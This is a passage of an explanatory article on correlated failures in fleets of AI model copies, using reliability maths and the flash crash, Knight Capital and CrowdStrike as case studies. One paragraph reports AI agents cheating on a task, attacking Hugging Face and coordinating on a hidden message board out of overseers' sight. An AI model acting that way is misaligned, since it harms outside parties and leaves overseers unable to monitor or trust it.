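# Correlated failures across many copies of one AI model acting at machine speed

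## What it means for many copies of one model to fail together

A correlated failure happens when several parts of a system fail together more often than chance alone would produce. Engineers face this problem with backup equipment, as do investors with portfolios. A second pump or bond protects its owner only to the extent that it doesn't fail for the same reason as the first. AI has an unusually pure form of this problem because companies run many copies of the same model. A large language model, a program that has learned to produce text by training on huge amounts of it, consists of billions of learned numbers called parameters. Training these parameters costs far more than copying them. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (Hammond, Chan and colleagues, 2025) points out that developers can therefore spread the cost of training over millions of instances.

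Each running instance of a model is a copy, and all the copies in service at a given time form a fleet. Many copies now work as agents, which means they use tools to take actions, such as sending payments, editing records or running code, with little or no human approval of each step. A person usually still has to act on a chatbot's wrong answer, but an agent acts on its own wrong answer, and thousands of copies can do so before anyone has looked at the first case.

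### Independent failures, common-mode failures and cascades

Suppose many copies of one model process invoices. On an ordinary day, one copy misreads a smudged total and another, at a different company, mixes up two suppliers. These failures are independent, so knowing about one gives no information about the other.

A common-mode failure occurs when several units fail from one shared cause, even if they have no contact with each other. *Risk Analysis Techniques for Governed LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2025), from the Australian research organisation Gradient Institute, gives an invented example. Five variants of one base model screen transactions for fraud. Fraudsters hit on a wording that the base model consistently misclassifies. All five agents miss the fraud, and the system reports high confidence because they agree. The shared flaw was there from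 the start, and the new wording was the trigger, which is the event or input that turns a shared flaw into an actual failure.

In a cascade, one unit's failure causes the next. Reid and colleagues imagine a manufacturer whose forecasting agent misreads "10.5K units" on a bar chart as "105K". A procurement agent then orders materials for 105,000 units, a planning agent rearranges the factory, and a logistics agent books a fleet of trucks. Those three agents accepted the wrong number but otherwise did their work competently, and the result could have been the same if they had run on three unrelated models.

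The two kinds of failure need different fixes. A check between the forecasting and procurement agents would stop the cascade, but cutting the links between the five fraud agents wouldn't prevent their shared failure, because they didn't need to communicate to fail together.

How far a cascade spreads depends on its branching ratio, the average number of further failures that each failure causes. In *Agentic AI Systems and Financial Stability* (2026), Nagaraj and Lee, two Federal Reserve economists writing in their own name, prove for a mathematical model of connected agents that cascades stay bounded when the ratio is below one and can spread through a large part of the fleet when it is above one. In the simplest case, with a ratio b below one, a single failure leads to an average total of 1/(1 − b) failures, including the first, so a ratio of 0.9 gives an average of ten.

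A single event can combine a common cause with spread from copy to copy. Suppose a bad instruction makes 1,000 copies in a large fleet fail at the same moment, and each failure then causes 0.9 more on average. The spread starts from 1,000 copies instead of one, so the expected total is about 10,000 failures. Sharing a model can also raise that average, because a message that misleads one copy will probably mislead another.

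An incident from 2026 seems to have involved both behavior spreading from agent to agent and a tendency the copies already shared. Agents that OpenAI was testing set up a hidden message board while they attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. In its written reasoning, one agent gave its peers' participation as a reason to continue, which looks like spread. Anderson observes in *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents* that agents were unlikely to find the board unless they were already exploring ways to cheat on their task, which suggests a shared tendency. OpenAI had deliberately disabled monitoring for these tests, and outside investigations were still under way when Anderson wrote in August, so it is unclear how much each mechanism contributed.

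Hammond and colleagues list "homogeneity and correlated failures" separately from error propagation, and expect a small number of similar models to power many agents. Reid and colleagues call the common-mode version of these failures "monoculture collapse". A monoculture arises when many users or organisations rely on one model or a few similar ones. According to Gradient Institute's *Scaling Sameness*, the International AI Safety Report, a review of the evidence on AI risks, has cited the institute's work. *Scaling Sameness* also acknowledges that monoculture collapse was largely a theoretical concern in mid-2025. Researchers have since measured how often different models make the same mistakes.

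### Four things that copies can share

Copies in a fleet can share a fault in their parameters, harness, inputs or infrastructure, so "the same model" only loosely describes what they have in common.

The parameters hold whatever the model has learned, including its blind spots. Hacker, Edwards and Kasirzadeh (2026), in *AI, Digital Platforms, and the New Systemic Risk*, give the example of a systematic bias in a leading language model, which would distort hiring, lending and content moderation at the same time. Different models can also share blind spots, because developers train them on much the same web text with similar methods. A provider can also change or withdraw the parameters. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (2026), a paper on insurance for AI agents, warns that the risks of many businesses may shift at once when a provider retires a popular model. It adds that this risk is mitigated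 because providers maintain several model families with different failure modes.

The harness is the software around the model that supplies its instructions, memory and tools. A mistake in a standard instruction reaches every copy that receives it. Fleets that run on different models can also share a flaw in a harness component. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* gives the example of a vulnerability in the Model Context Protocol, a widely adopted standard for connecting models to tools.

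The trigger is often an input that all the copies read, such as a news item, a popular web page, a price feed or the date. Anderson worries about agents inside an AI company that all work in one large code repository, where a single feature of the shared code could set off the same misbehaviour in all of them.

Infrastructure means the data centres, networks, login services and model providers' servers on which the copies depend. An infrastructure failure typically stops the copies, whereas a flaw in the parameters leaves them running but doing the wrong thing. *Regulating autonomous and agentic AI* (2026) treats infrastructure concentration and correlated behaviour as separate systemic risks. It also contrasts agents with people, whose correlated behaviour it describes as always intentional. That goes too far, because depositors in a bank run act alike without agreeing to beforehand.

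Deployments can share one layer without sharing the others. For example, a company can run models from two developers in one data centre. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) accordingly asks for tests across deployments that share models, tools or infrastructure. The list omits shared inputs, which probably belong on it.

### Why identical parameters do not mean identical actions

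Copies of a model can behave differently even though they have the same parameters. A language model computes a probability for each possible next word or word fragment, and the software usually draws one at random, so two copies can answer the same question differently. Reid and colleagues also note that a change of phrasing or spelling can alter an agent's performance dramatically. Two copies that have worked for hours on different jobs will have different text in their context, and either may have lost track of an early instruction.

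Variation among copies gives only limited protection against failing together. Suppose a trigger reaches all of a million copies, and each fails independently with probability 0.3. About 300,000 copies will fail, with a standard deviation of about 460. Random sampling therefore has almost no effect on the number of failures, though it determines which copies fail. Differences in input and context help more, at least when they keep the trigger from reaching some of the copies.

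### Illustration 1: a million copies

Suppose each of a million copies fails on a given day with probability 0.0001. If the failures are independent, about 100 copies fail per day, with a standard deviation of √(1,000,000 × 0.0001 × 0.9999), or about 10. On nearly every day, between 70 and 130 copies fail, so a repair team can plan for that.

Now suppose that the failures are fully correlated, so that on any day either every copy fails or none does. Each copy still has a 0.0001 probability of failing on a given day, so all million fail together on one day in 10,000, or roughly once in 27 years. The average is still 100 failures per day, but the standard deviation is about 10,000.

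Anyone who judged the two fleets by experience would wrongly pick the correlated one. It has about a 96% chance of getting through a year without a failure, while the independent fleet has about 36,500 failures in the same year. Testing one copy at a time does not help either, because a single copy is equally reliable in both fleets.

### Illustration 2: two redundant units

Real systems lie somewhere between these extremes. The simplest way nuclear engineers model them is with the beta-factor model, which attributes a share β of each unit's failure probability to causes that disable all the units together, and the rest to independent causes.

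Two pumps can each do a job alone, and each fails with probability 0.01 when needed. If the failures are independent, both pumps fail with probability 0.01 × 0.01 = 0.0001. With β = 0.1, common causes disable both with probability 0.1 × 0.01 = 0.001. Each pump also fails for reasons of its own with probability 0.009, and two such failures coincide with probability 0.009² = 0.000081. The total is about 0.0011, or about eleven times the independent figure, even though only a tenth of each pump's failures have a common cause.

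Adding a third pump barely helps. If the pumps failed independently, it would cut the probability of total failure to one in a million. Under the beta-factor model, the probability is still slightly above one in a thousand, because the common causes that disable the first two pumps also disable the third.

The beta model allows only for the failure of single units or of the entire group, according to PTC's *Common Cause Failure Models*, a manual for reliability software. This limitation hardly matters for two pumps, but it matters a good deal for a fleet. The copies that failed with probability 0.3 above fit neither case. *Common-Cause Failure Parameter Estimates with Causal Alpha Factor Model* (Ma, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) reports that risk assessments for commercial nuclear plants mostly use other models, among them the alpha-factor model, which gives a separate probability to exactly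 two units failing, exactly three, and so on. Nobody could estimate a million such probabilities for a fleet of AI agents. It is more practical to measure the share of copies that fail when a particular trigger arrives.

### The correlation floor

Organisations often put one question to several copies of a model and average the answers or take a vote. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (2026) points out that the classical results behind this practice assume independent errors, while language-model agents often share training data and fail in correlated ways.

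Let N copies estimate the same quantity. The error of each copy has variance s² (the square of the standard deviation), and any two errors have correlation r, where 0 means unrelated and 1 means that they always move together. The variance of the sum of the errors contains N variances of s² each. It also contains N(N − 1) covariances of r·s² each, one for every ordered pair of copies. Dividing by N² gives the variance of the average:

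Var(average) = [N·s² + N(N − 1)·r·s²] / N² = (1 − r)·s²/N + r·s²

The term (1 − r)·s²/N shrinks towards zero as the number of copies grows. The other term, r·s², is the correlation floor. It does not contain N, so adding copies does not reduce it. With s² = 1 and r = 0.3, the variance is 0.37 for ten copies, 0.307 for a hundred, and 0.300 for a million. A million copies therefore do only slightly better than three fully independent estimators, whose variance would be 0.333.

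Even a weak correlation matters in a large fleet. In the first illustration, r = 0.01 would raise the standard deviation of the daily number of failures from 10 to about 1,000. The formula covers only the scatter of errors. A constant bias shared by every copy shifts the average itself, and averaging does not remove it.

A shared error looks like corroboration to whoever reads the answers, as Gradient Institute stresses. Suppose three copies are each wrong on one question in ten. If their errors are independent, all three are wrong on one question in a thousand. If they always err together and in the same way, they agree on a wrong answer one time in ten, and their agreement adds no evidence beyond a single copy's answer.

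Variance understates the problem, because supervisors care most about the worst days. Nagaraj and Lee therefore calculate expected shortfall, the average harm over the worst fraction q of cases. In their model, each agent's harm has a random part of its own, plus a shock of size M that strikes the whole fleet with probability p. As the fleet grows, the agents' own parts average out to a constant, but the shock remains. If p is smaller than q, the shock adds M·p/q to the average harm per agent in the worst cases, compared with M·p over all cases. For a shock of size 100 with probability 0.001, it adds 10 to the average over the worst 1% of cases and 0.1 to the average over all cases.

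Nagaraj and Lee prove that such a floor exists but not how high it is, since they calibrate none of their numbers to a real deployment. *Why Better Models Can Create Riskier Systems* (2026) also predicts that correlated risk persists as a population of agents grows, but leaves testing larger populations to future work. Mixing different models does not always remove the floor. Nagaraj and Lee prove that agents that defer to one another more heavily under stress will move together even if each runs a different model.

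### The intervention window

A fault that affects the whole fleet may still do little damage if somebody stops it early. The intervention window for a given amount of harm is the time from when the trigger takes effect until the harm would reach that amount, minus the time people need to notice the problem, decide on a response and carry it out, for instance by revoking the agents' access. If no time is left, people cannot prevent that amount of harm, and only an automatic measure still can.

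Whether an operator can intervene in time depends on how much harm is chosen as the threshold. An operator may be far too late for the first hundred customers but in time for the next million. It also depends on the kind of failure. A cascade has early victims, and someone who spots them may be able to protect the rest. A common-mode failure with a simultaneous trigger gives no such warning, although the harm may still build up over minutes or hours as each copy repeats its mistake.

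Nagaraj and Lee describe a "speed mismatch" between agents that act quickly and controls that respond slowly, and they count only controls that take effect before the harm occurs. In their model, a crisis worsens the mismatch because dormant capabilities activate while human review reaches its capacity. They conclude that only prevention works against irreversible harm, but they explicitly assume that no review can intercept the action before it takes place. A rule that holds a payment or a deletion until a person approves it would make that assumption false for that action, but the owner would lose the speed they bought the agent for.

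## The 2010 flash crash: automated traders withdrawing within minutes

On the afternoon of 6 May 2010, US share prices collapsed and then recovered within about half an hour, in what traders now call the flash crash. The Dow Jones Industrial Average, an index of 30 large companies, lost nearly 1,000 points in minutes, according to FOW's *Regulators focus on S&P 500 futures in ‘flash crash’ probe*. The trading firms involved were competitors and did not share code, but many of their programs stopped buying at almost the same moment. The crash shows that systems can fail together even when they have little in common.

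The official account comes from the staffs of the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which oversees US share trading, and the Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC), which oversees US futures trading. They released it on 30 September 2010, according to the CFTC's *Staff Report on May 6, 2010 Market Events*. In *The Flash Crash*, Kirilenko, Kyle and colleagues quote this account at length and use the exchange's records of every transaction to examine the crash.

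The crash began in a futures contract called the E-mini, whose value tracks the S&P 500 index of large US companies. It trades only on an electronic platform in Chicago, and one contract was then worth about $50,000. Investors use it to bet on the whole market or to protect themselves against a fall. Share prices tend to move after the E-mini does.

### From the first sale to the recovery

Investors were already nervous that day about a possible Greek default. By 2:30 p.m. the buy orders waiting in the E-mini market had shrunk by 55%, according to *The 10th Anniversary of the Flash Crash*, a review by the securities industry trade body SIFMA. Two minutes later a mutual-fund company began to sell 75,000 contracts, worth about $4.1 billion, to protect its shareholdings. It used a program that aimed to sell 9% of the market's volume from the previous minute, regardless of price or speed.

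The timeline below is in New York time. It combines the regulators' findings, some of them as quoted in FOW's *Big E-Mini trade on a bad day caused flash crash, say regulators*, with records from CME Group, which runs the Chicago exchange.

| Time (p.m.) | Event |
|---|---|
| 2:30 | Waiting buy orders in the E-mini are down to $2.7 billion, from $6.0 billion. |
| 2:32 | The program starts selling. |
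| 2:41–2:44 | The E-mini falls by about 3%. |
| 2:45:13–2:45:27 | High-frequency traders trade over 27,000 contracts, about 49% of the volume, but add only about 200 to their holdings. The price falls another 1.7%. |
| 2:45:28 | The price drops 12.75 points in about half a second, and the exchange's software pauses trading. |
| 2:45:33 | Trading resumes at about 1,056.50 points and the price soon begins to rise. |
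| 2:47:15 | Procter & Gamble shares reach a low of $39.37. |
| 2:47:54 | Accenture shares trade at one cent. |
| About 2:51 | The program finishes selling. |
| 3:08 | The E-mini is back near its level before the drop. |

High-frequency traders are firms whose programs buy and sell rapidly and try to hold little at any moment. They were among the first buyers of the contracts that the mutual-fund company sold. Arbitrageurs, who profit from price gaps between markets, also bought E-minis while selling the matching shares or funds. Their trades carried the selling pressure from Chicago into the stock market.

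By 2:45:28 fewer than 1,050 contracts of buy orders remained, less than 1% of the number that morning. The last plunge was a small cascade of stop orders, which are standing instructions to sell once the price falls to a set level. Many investors had left such orders, so each sale could push the price down far enough to trigger the next. According to the exchange's account, published by the SEC, the last 6 points of the drop took 5 milliseconds and involved about 400 contracts of stop orders.

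The exchange's automatic safeguard against this was called Stop Logic. When stop orders threatened to move the E-mini by more than 6 points, the software halted trades for five seconds. Traders could still enter, change or cancel orders, and an auction then set a new price, as at the start of each trading day. The pause broke the chain of stop orders and gave buyers time to return. Prices began to recover as soon as trading resumed, so the pause probably helped a great deal, though nobody can know how the market would have moved without it. No person could have acted within the final half second, but the mutual-fund company had 13 minutes to stop its own program.

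### How selling led to more selling

The program's rule treated high volume as a sign that the market could absorb more sales. That is often true, but here much of the volume came from high-frequency traders who had bought contracts from the program, soon wanted to reduce their holdings, and sold to one another. The program responded to this volume by selling more in the following minute, which left the same traders with still more contracts to get rid of.

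Suppose each contract that the program sells changes hands k times within a minute, counting the first sale. Those trades add k contracts to the volume, so the program sells 0.09 × k more contracts in the next minute. Sales keep growing if this number, the branching ratio from the previous section, is greater than one, which happens when k exceeds about 11. With k = 2, each sale leads to 0.18 further sales and the effect soon dies out, while with k = 12, each leads to 1.08 and sales grow from minute to minute until the order is complete.

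Nobody has published a value of k for that afternoon, but in the 14 seconds before the final plunge, high-frequency traders traded about 135 contracts for every one they added to their holdings. Much of the volume was therefore not new demand.

The program's later sales show that volume was only part of the problem. It sold about 35,000 contracts in the 13 minutes to 2:45, or roughly 2,700 a minute. It then sold the other 40,000 in six or seven minutes, more than twice as fast, while the price was rising. Buyers had returned by then, so the market could absorb the faster selling.

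### Why separate firms behaved like copies

Kirilenko and colleagues sorted more than 15,000 trading accounts by their behaviour on the three days before the crash and on the day itself. They classed 16 accounts as high-frequency traders because they traded most often while keeping their holdings small. This group never held more than about 4,000 contracts in total on any of the four days, and slower intermediaries, which the study calls market makers, never held more than 1,500. In the minutes before the crash, long-term investors wanted to sell about 30,000 more contracts than other long-term investors wanted to buy.

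These limits make sense for each firm because a trader who earns a tiny margin on each contract can lose far more than that by holding thousands of contracts as the price falls. Programmers at different firms can therefore arrive at similar limits without copying each other. On an ordinary day, one firm reaches its limit while another can still buy. On 6 May all of them faced the same large seller and the same falling price, so they reached their limits together.

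The firms' programs do not seem to have malfunctioned the way Knight Capital's did in 2012. Kirilenko and colleagues found that the relationship between high-frequency traders' holdings and price changes was the same during the crash as on the three days before it. These traders' share of trading fell only from 34% to 29%. They sold about 2,000 contracts aggressively shortly before the pause, while the market makers held on to theirs until after it. "Withdrawal" is a slightly misleading word for what high-frequency traders did in the E-mini, because they kept trading but had almost no room to take on more contracts.

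According to the staff report, many firms' automated systems in the stock market paused when prices moved past preset thresholds, so that people could check the data and the firm's risks. Some firms then traded less, and others left the market altogether. Each pause protected the firm that made it, but together the pauses removed the buyers who supported prices for everyone else.

Firms with different thresholds could still stop trading at almost the same time. If they stop at falls of 2%, 3% and 4%, a fall of nearly 5% in under five minutes triggers all three thresholds before most people understand what is happening.

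Individual shares kept falling after the E-mini began to recover. The New York Stock Exchange had slowed trading in Procter & Gamble, 3M and Accenture, but CME Group noted that orders for them moved to other venues, which may have had fewer buyers and had not fully coordinated their rules with New York's. Some orders hit "stub quotes", placeholder prices as low as a cent that firms post when they don't want to trade. Between 2:40 and 3:00, over 20,000 trades in more than 300 securities were made at prices at least 60% away from their 2:40 levels. The exchanges later cancelled nearly 21,000 trades as erroneous, according to PLANSPONSOR's *Regulators Release Flash Crash Probe Report*.

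### The dispute over the cause

The staff report identified the mutual-fund company's order as the trigger. CME Group (2010) disputed this the day after the report's release. The order made up only 1.3% of that day's E-mini volume, and the seller accounted for less than 5% of sales in the steepest three and a half minutes of the decline. The seller sold more than half of its contracts while the market was rising. CME called the order a legitimate hedge and pointed to bad economic news from Europe.

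The 5% figure is weaker evidence than it looks because the program based its sales on the previous minute's volume, so its share had to fall whenever trading sped up. If volume doubles from one minute to the next, 9% of the earlier volume is 4.5% of the current volume. The program's rule would produce a low share in the steepest minutes, so a low share then does not show that the earlier sales were harmless. The sales during the rally are better evidence, since they show that the market could absorb an order of this size without crashing, though not that it could do so at 2:40, when buyers were scarce. CME Group also had a reason to defend its market, which the regulators had identified as where the crash started.

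The role of high-frequency traders is also contested. *The Flash Crash* (Kirilenko, Samadi and colleagues, 2010), a draft of the Kirilenko study, concluded that high-frequency traders had not triggered the crash but that their responses had "exacerbated" volatility. The published version puts more emphasis on the finding that their behaviour did not change. These findings are compatible because a program can follow its usual pattern and still make an unusual fall worse, especially if it normally sells when its holdings are full.

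Kirilenko and colleagues cite other work, by Menkveld and Yueshen, which suggests that the arbitrage link between the E-mini and the largest S&P 500 fund may have broken down. They also cite a study by Easley and colleagues that found abnormal trading patterns in the hours before the crash. Bart Chilton, then a CFTC commissioner, argued in *Crash Cart* (2010) that there was "no one culprit".

In April 2015 US authorities charged Navinder Singh Sarao, who traded from a house in west London, with spoofing, which means placing orders with the intention of cancelling them before anyone can accept them. They alleged that on the day of the crash his large sell orders misled other traders about supply and contributed to the imbalance. Sarao pleaded guilty to spoofing and wire fraud in 2016.

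Sarao's guilty plea establishes that he manipulated the market, but not how much this contributed to the crash. Kirilenko and colleagues could not have measured the effect from their transaction records, which leave out orders that never led to a trade. If the false orders did contribute, they did so because trading programs at many firms read the same public list of orders.

Most of this dispute is about who or what triggered the crash. The competing explanations are all compatible with the view that few traders were able or willing to absorb a sudden wave of sales. Catching one spoofer or slowing one mutual fund would have left the market vulnerable to the next large seller.

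### The circuit breakers that followed

Regulators responded mainly with circuit breakers, rules that automatically halt or slow trading when a price crosses a preset limit. The US already had market-wide halts, but the fall on 6 May was too small to trigger them. The SEC and the exchanges first tried a halt for single shares. If the price of an S&P 500 share moved by 10% or more within five minutes, trading in it stopped for five minutes.

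That rule acted only after a trade had occurred at a bad price. Its successor, limit up-limit down, blocks such trades beforehand. The SEC approved it as a pilot in 2012 and made it permanent in 2019. A central processor averages each share's trades over the previous five minutes and sets a band around that average (Federal Register, 2024). The band is 5% on each side for most large companies and 10% for many smaller ones. A share with a 5% band that has averaged $100 can trade only between $95 and $105.

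A gradual fall lowers the average, and the band moves down with it, but a sudden fall reaches the band's edge. If the market stays there for 15 seconds, trading in that share pauses for five minutes so that buyers and sellers can find a new price.

Regulators also tightened the market-wide rule. A fall of 7% or 13% in the S&P 500 from the previous day's close now stops all share trading for 15 minutes, and a fall of 20% ends trading for the day. Both rules apply on every exchange, so traders can no longer avoid a halt by sending orders to another one.

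### 24 August 2015: the halts fail together

The first severe test of the new rules came on a Monday morning five years later. US shares opened sharply lower after markets abroad fell. According to the summary of SEC staff research reproduced in Hedge Fund Alpha's *Equity Market Volatility*, the largest fund that tracks the S&P 500 opened 5.2% down at 9:30 and was 7.8% down by 9:35. It had recovered past its opening price by 9:40.

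The limit up-limit down rule halted trading 1,278 times. According to InvestmentNews' *SEC report revisits sting of unsolved Aug. 24 market slide*, 1,058 of these halts were in 327 exchange-traded products, an average of more than three each. About 80% of all exchange-traded products had no halts. Most of these products are funds that hold a basket of shares or other assets and trade on an exchange like a single share.

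A fund's price normally stays close to the value of what it holds because arbitrageurs buy whichever is cheaper and sell the other. To do this they need current prices for both and the ability to trade both. That morning they often lacked one or the other. By 9:35 the New York Stock Exchange, which opens volatile shares partly by hand, had opened only 38% of its S&P 500 companies. Trading halts in the funds then stopped arbitrageurs from correcting the funds' prices. Some funds traded far below the value of their holdings, as SEC chair Mary Jo White reported in Markets Media's *August Volatility Draws SEC Scrutiny on ETFs*.

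Missing share prices cannot fully explain the volatility, because a fund that tracks the Nasdaq 100 was extremely volatile even though all Nasdaq shares had opened on time. The SEC staff also found that displayed orders near the current price for exchange-traded products were down more than 90% from usual, just as a surge of selling arrived. Financial Advisor's *NYSE Arca Rules Partly Responsible for August ETF Rout, SEC Says* reports that many investors had sent market orders, which execute at whatever price is available.

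The halts shared a flaw. If a security had no trade in its opening auction, the rule used the midpoint between the best offers to buy and sell as its first reference price. Suppose a fund is worth $42, but nervous traders will buy only at $40 and sell only at $60. The midpoint is $50, and a 10% band then allows trades only between $45 and $55. The fund cannot trade at its correct price, so trading halts. The exchanges found that most halts had hit securities without an opening trade, and the rule changed in July 2016, according to the SEC. The same formula applied to thousands of securities, so the safeguard suffered a common-mode failure on a morning when many of them lacked a sound opening price.

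The market-wide breaker failed in the opposite way, by not triggering. It triggers when the S&P 500 index falls by 7%, but the index fell by only 5.2% that morning, although the fund that tracks it fell by 7.8% and the actual value of that fund's shares fell by 8%. The index used prices from each share's main exchange, and for New York shares that had not yet opened, it still used Friday's closing price. The SEC staff judged that these old prices likely made the fall look smaller, and that with current prices the index would probably have crossed the 7% limit. It is hard to tell whether a 15-minute halt would have helped, since prices began to recover within minutes without one.

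### Changes since then

The market-wide circuit breaker first stopped trading under its current limits in March 2020, on four days at the start of the Covid-19 pandemic. In 2023 the exchanges proposed narrower price bands for most funds. They found that in most cases where a narrower band would have blocked a trade, the price moved back within five to ten minutes, which suggests that the trade had happened at a bad price.

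The SEC refused to narrow the bands in September 2024. The exchanges had pooled the trades of over 2,000 funds, so a few heavily traded funds dominated the result, and the SEC feared that narrower bands would interrupt genuine price changes in the others. A circuit breaker has to distinguish a failure from real news, and a limit that does this well for one security can do it badly for another. The LULD Plan's *LULD 2025 Annual Report*, the exchanges' latest evaluation, found no need to adjust the bands again.

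CME Group's *Velocity Logic* describes another circuit breaker at the Chicago exchange, which acts when a price moves by more than a set amount within a set time.

US exchanges are now extending these protections to overnight trading. Nasdaq and NYSE Arca begin trading for 23 hours a day on 6 December 2026, according to MarketWatch's *You will soon be able to trade stocks almost all day long* (2026), and the SEC (2026) has approved price bands for the new hours. The overnight bands are much wider than the daytime ones. For shares priced at $1 or more, they are 20% or $3 on each side, whichever is greater, so a $10 share could fall to $7 before the band blocked a trade. Wide bands avoid needless halts when few people are trading, but they let a sudden fall go much further before anything stops it.

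## Knight Capital and CrowdStrike: one faulty change sent to many machines

In the flash crash, trading programs reacted to an outside shock, a large sell order in a volatile market. A company can also trigger a shared failure itself by changing the software on many machines. AI developers make this kind of change when they update a model for all its users. Knight Capital, a US stockbroker, lost about $460 million after 45 minutes of unwanted trading on 1 August 2012. On 19 July 2024 CrowdStrike, a computer security company, released a file that crashed about 8.5 million computers. It withdrew the file after 78 minutes, but some customers needed days to restore their machines.

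### Knight Capital: the server that missed an update

Knight handled about 10% of all trading in US-listed shares. Its order router, SMARS, split customers' orders into smaller "child" orders and sent them to exchanges. The New York Stock Exchange planned to start a programme for small investors' orders on 1 August, and Knight wrote new router code so that its customers could take part. The SEC's *Order Instituting Administrative and Cease-and-Desist Proceedings* (2013) describes what happened next. Knight settled the case without admitting or denying the findings.

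Knight intended the new code to replace Power Peg, an old function that it had stopped using in 2003 but never deleted. The new code reused a flag, a yes-or-no marker on an order, that had once switched Power Peg on. Power Peg originally counted the shares traded and stopped sending child orders once the customer's order was complete. In 2005 Knight moved this counter to another part of the router and did not retest Power Peg, which could no longer detect when an order was complete.

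Starting on 27 July, Knight installed the new code on a few servers at a time. A technician failed to copy it to one of the eight servers, and Knight had no rule requiring a second person to check the work. On that server, the flag still switched on Power Peg.

Knight had therefore used a staged rollout, in which a change goes to a small share of machines first and to more only if nothing goes wrong. The stages probably could not have revealed the mistake, because the exchange's programme had not started and the router had no live orders for it. A stage tests a change only if the machines use it before the next stage begins.

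The first warning came at 8:01 a.m. on 1 August, when some early orders reached the router and one of Knight's systems began sending emails about a router error described as "Power Peg disabled". It sent 97 of them to a group of employees before the market opened at 9:30. Knight had not designed these messages as alerts, and staff did not usually read them when they arrived. They had 89 minutes to fix the server before it made any unwanted trades.

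After the market opened, the seven updated servers handled their orders correctly, but the eighth kept sending child orders for customer orders that had already been filled. Over about 45 minutes, 212 small customer orders led to 4 million trades in 154 stocks. In 37 of those stocks, Knight accounted for more than half of the trading and the price moved by more than 10%, so other investors bought and sold at distorted prices.

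### How the repair spread the fault

Knight had no procedure for an incident like this, so its technology team looked for the cause while the router kept trading. In one attempted fix, the team removed the new code from the seven servers where it was working properly.

Going back to the previous version was understandable, since the trouble had started on the new code's first day of use and this is a common remedy for a bad update. But incoming orders still carried the flag. Without the new code, the seven servers handled the flag the old way and started Power Peg too.

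If the router divided flagged orders evenly among its servers, one in eight would have set off Power Peg before the repair, and all of them would have afterwards. The SEC did not report when the team removed the code, so nobody can calculate from its findings how much of the loss the repair caused.

The fault began on one machine that differed from the rest, and the attempted repair made all eight fail in the same way. To roll back safely, Knight would have had to remove the flag from incoming orders as well as the new code from the machines. It could also have disconnected the router from the market, which would have worked even if nobody understood the cause. The SEC criticised Knight for giving its technology staff no clear guidance on when to disconnect it.

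### The loss per minute

A loss of $460 million over 45 minutes averages about $10.2 million a minute, or $170,000 a second. The rate probably rose after the failed repair, and the final loss also depended on the prices Knight got when it later closed its unwanted positions.

By the end, Knight had bought about $3.5 billion more than it had sold in 80 stocks, and sold about $3.15 billion more than it had bought in 74 others. Together these positions came to $6.65 billion, so they grew by an average of $148 million a minute. They built up in an internal account with a $2 million limit, which they would have passed in less than a second at the average rate.

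Knight had not connected the limit to the router, so nothing happened when the account exceeded it. The firm's main monitoring tool relied on people to watch it, did not display the limits, and fell behind when trading was heavy. Senior staff noticed large positions when the market opened, but the account combined positions from several sources, and they could not quickly tell where these came from. Most of the delay therefore came after staff first noticed the positions, while people tried to work out what was wrong.

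An automatic stop could have halted the router before anyone diagnosed the fault. In one of its trading groups, Knight already had automatic stops that shut down some strategies when their losses passed a limit, but it had none for the router.

### What Knight had to change

Knight paid a penalty of $12 million, about as much as it lost in an average 70 seconds of the failure. The case was the first that the SEC brought under a 2010 rule requiring brokers to control the risks of their access to the market (SEC, 2013). Knight also had to hire an independent consultant to review how it released software, limited its trading and responded to incidents, and then adopt the consultant's recommendations. The consultant had to check the new controls again within 180 days of certifying them. The consultant reported to the firm and the SEC's staff, and the SEC did not require anyone to publish the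 reports, so outsiders cannot tell from the settlement how well the changes worked.

The SEC did describe an earlier repair that was too narrow. In October 2011, ten months before the router failed, one of Knight's trading desks accidentally used test data to quote live prices, and the firm lost nearly $7.5 million. Knight fixed the system involved but did not ask whether its other systems could also send large numbers of wrong orders.

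### CrowdStrike: 21 fields and 20 values

CrowdStrike's Falcon sensor is a program that checks a computer for signs of attack. Part of it runs in the kernel, the core of the operating system. Microsoft's *Windows Security best practices for integrating and managing security tools* (2024) explains that security companies run software there because it can monitor the whole system and is harder for attackers to disable. But kernel code cannot fail and restart like an ordinary application, so a serious error stops the entire computer.

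CrowdStrike released new versions of the sensor in stages, but it also sent small files of detection rules 10 to 12 times a day. Adam Meyers, a senior vice president, described this practice at a congressional hearing in September 2024. According to the transcript, the House Committee on Homeland Security's *An Outage Strikes* (2025), CrowdStrike regarded the rule files as configuration rather than code and sent them to all customers "in one session".

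CrowdStrike's *External Technical Root Cause Analysis* (2024) traces the crash to a February 2024 sensor version that could apply a new type of rule for detecting attacks that abuse the ways Windows programs exchange data. The rule type's definition listed 21 input fields, but the sensor's code supplied only 20 values.

The mismatch did no harm as long as the 21st field of every rule contained a wildcard, a symbol that matches anything, because the sensor then did not need to read the missing value. All 12 automated test cases used a wildcard in that field, as did the first rules CrowdStrike sent to customers. Those rules worked, which made the company more confident in its checks. The staged release of the sensor could not expose the flaw either, because no machine in any stage received a rule that used the 21st field.

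Just before release, another check, a program called the Content Validator, compared each new file with the definition of its rule type. The definition listed 21 fields, so the validator approved a rule that used all 21. The validator and the faulty file both relied on the wrong assumption that the sensor supplied all 21 fields, so running the validator again would have given the same result. CrowdStrike needed a check that compared the definition with the fields the sensor supplied.

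At 04:09 UTC on 19 July, CrowdStrike released two new rules, one of which required a specific value in the 21st field. The next time Windows notified the sensor of the relevant kind of activity, the sensor looked for the 21st entry in a list of 20. It read whatever lay next in memory, treated that as the location of some text, and tried to read from an invalid address, which crashed Windows. Microsoft examined crash reports from its customers and confirmed that CrowdStrike's driver had tried to read invalid memory, but it did not investigate how the file led to that error.

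According to CrowdStrike's *Preliminary Post Incident Review (PIR)* (2024), the company withdrew the faulty file at 05:27 UTC. Computers that were offline during the 78 minutes the file was available were unaffected, as were Mac and Linux machines. Microsoft's *Helping our customers through the CrowdStrike outage* (2024) estimates that the update affected 8.5 million Windows devices, less than 1% of all Windows machines. Many of them belonged to organisations that run critical services, so the outage grounded flights, delayed surgery and disrupted emergency calls.

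If the machines had received the file at a steady rate, it would have affected about 109,000 of them every minute. But most may have downloaded it in the first ten minutes, in which case withdrawing it after half an hour would have saved few machines.

### Why withdrawing the file did not repair the machines

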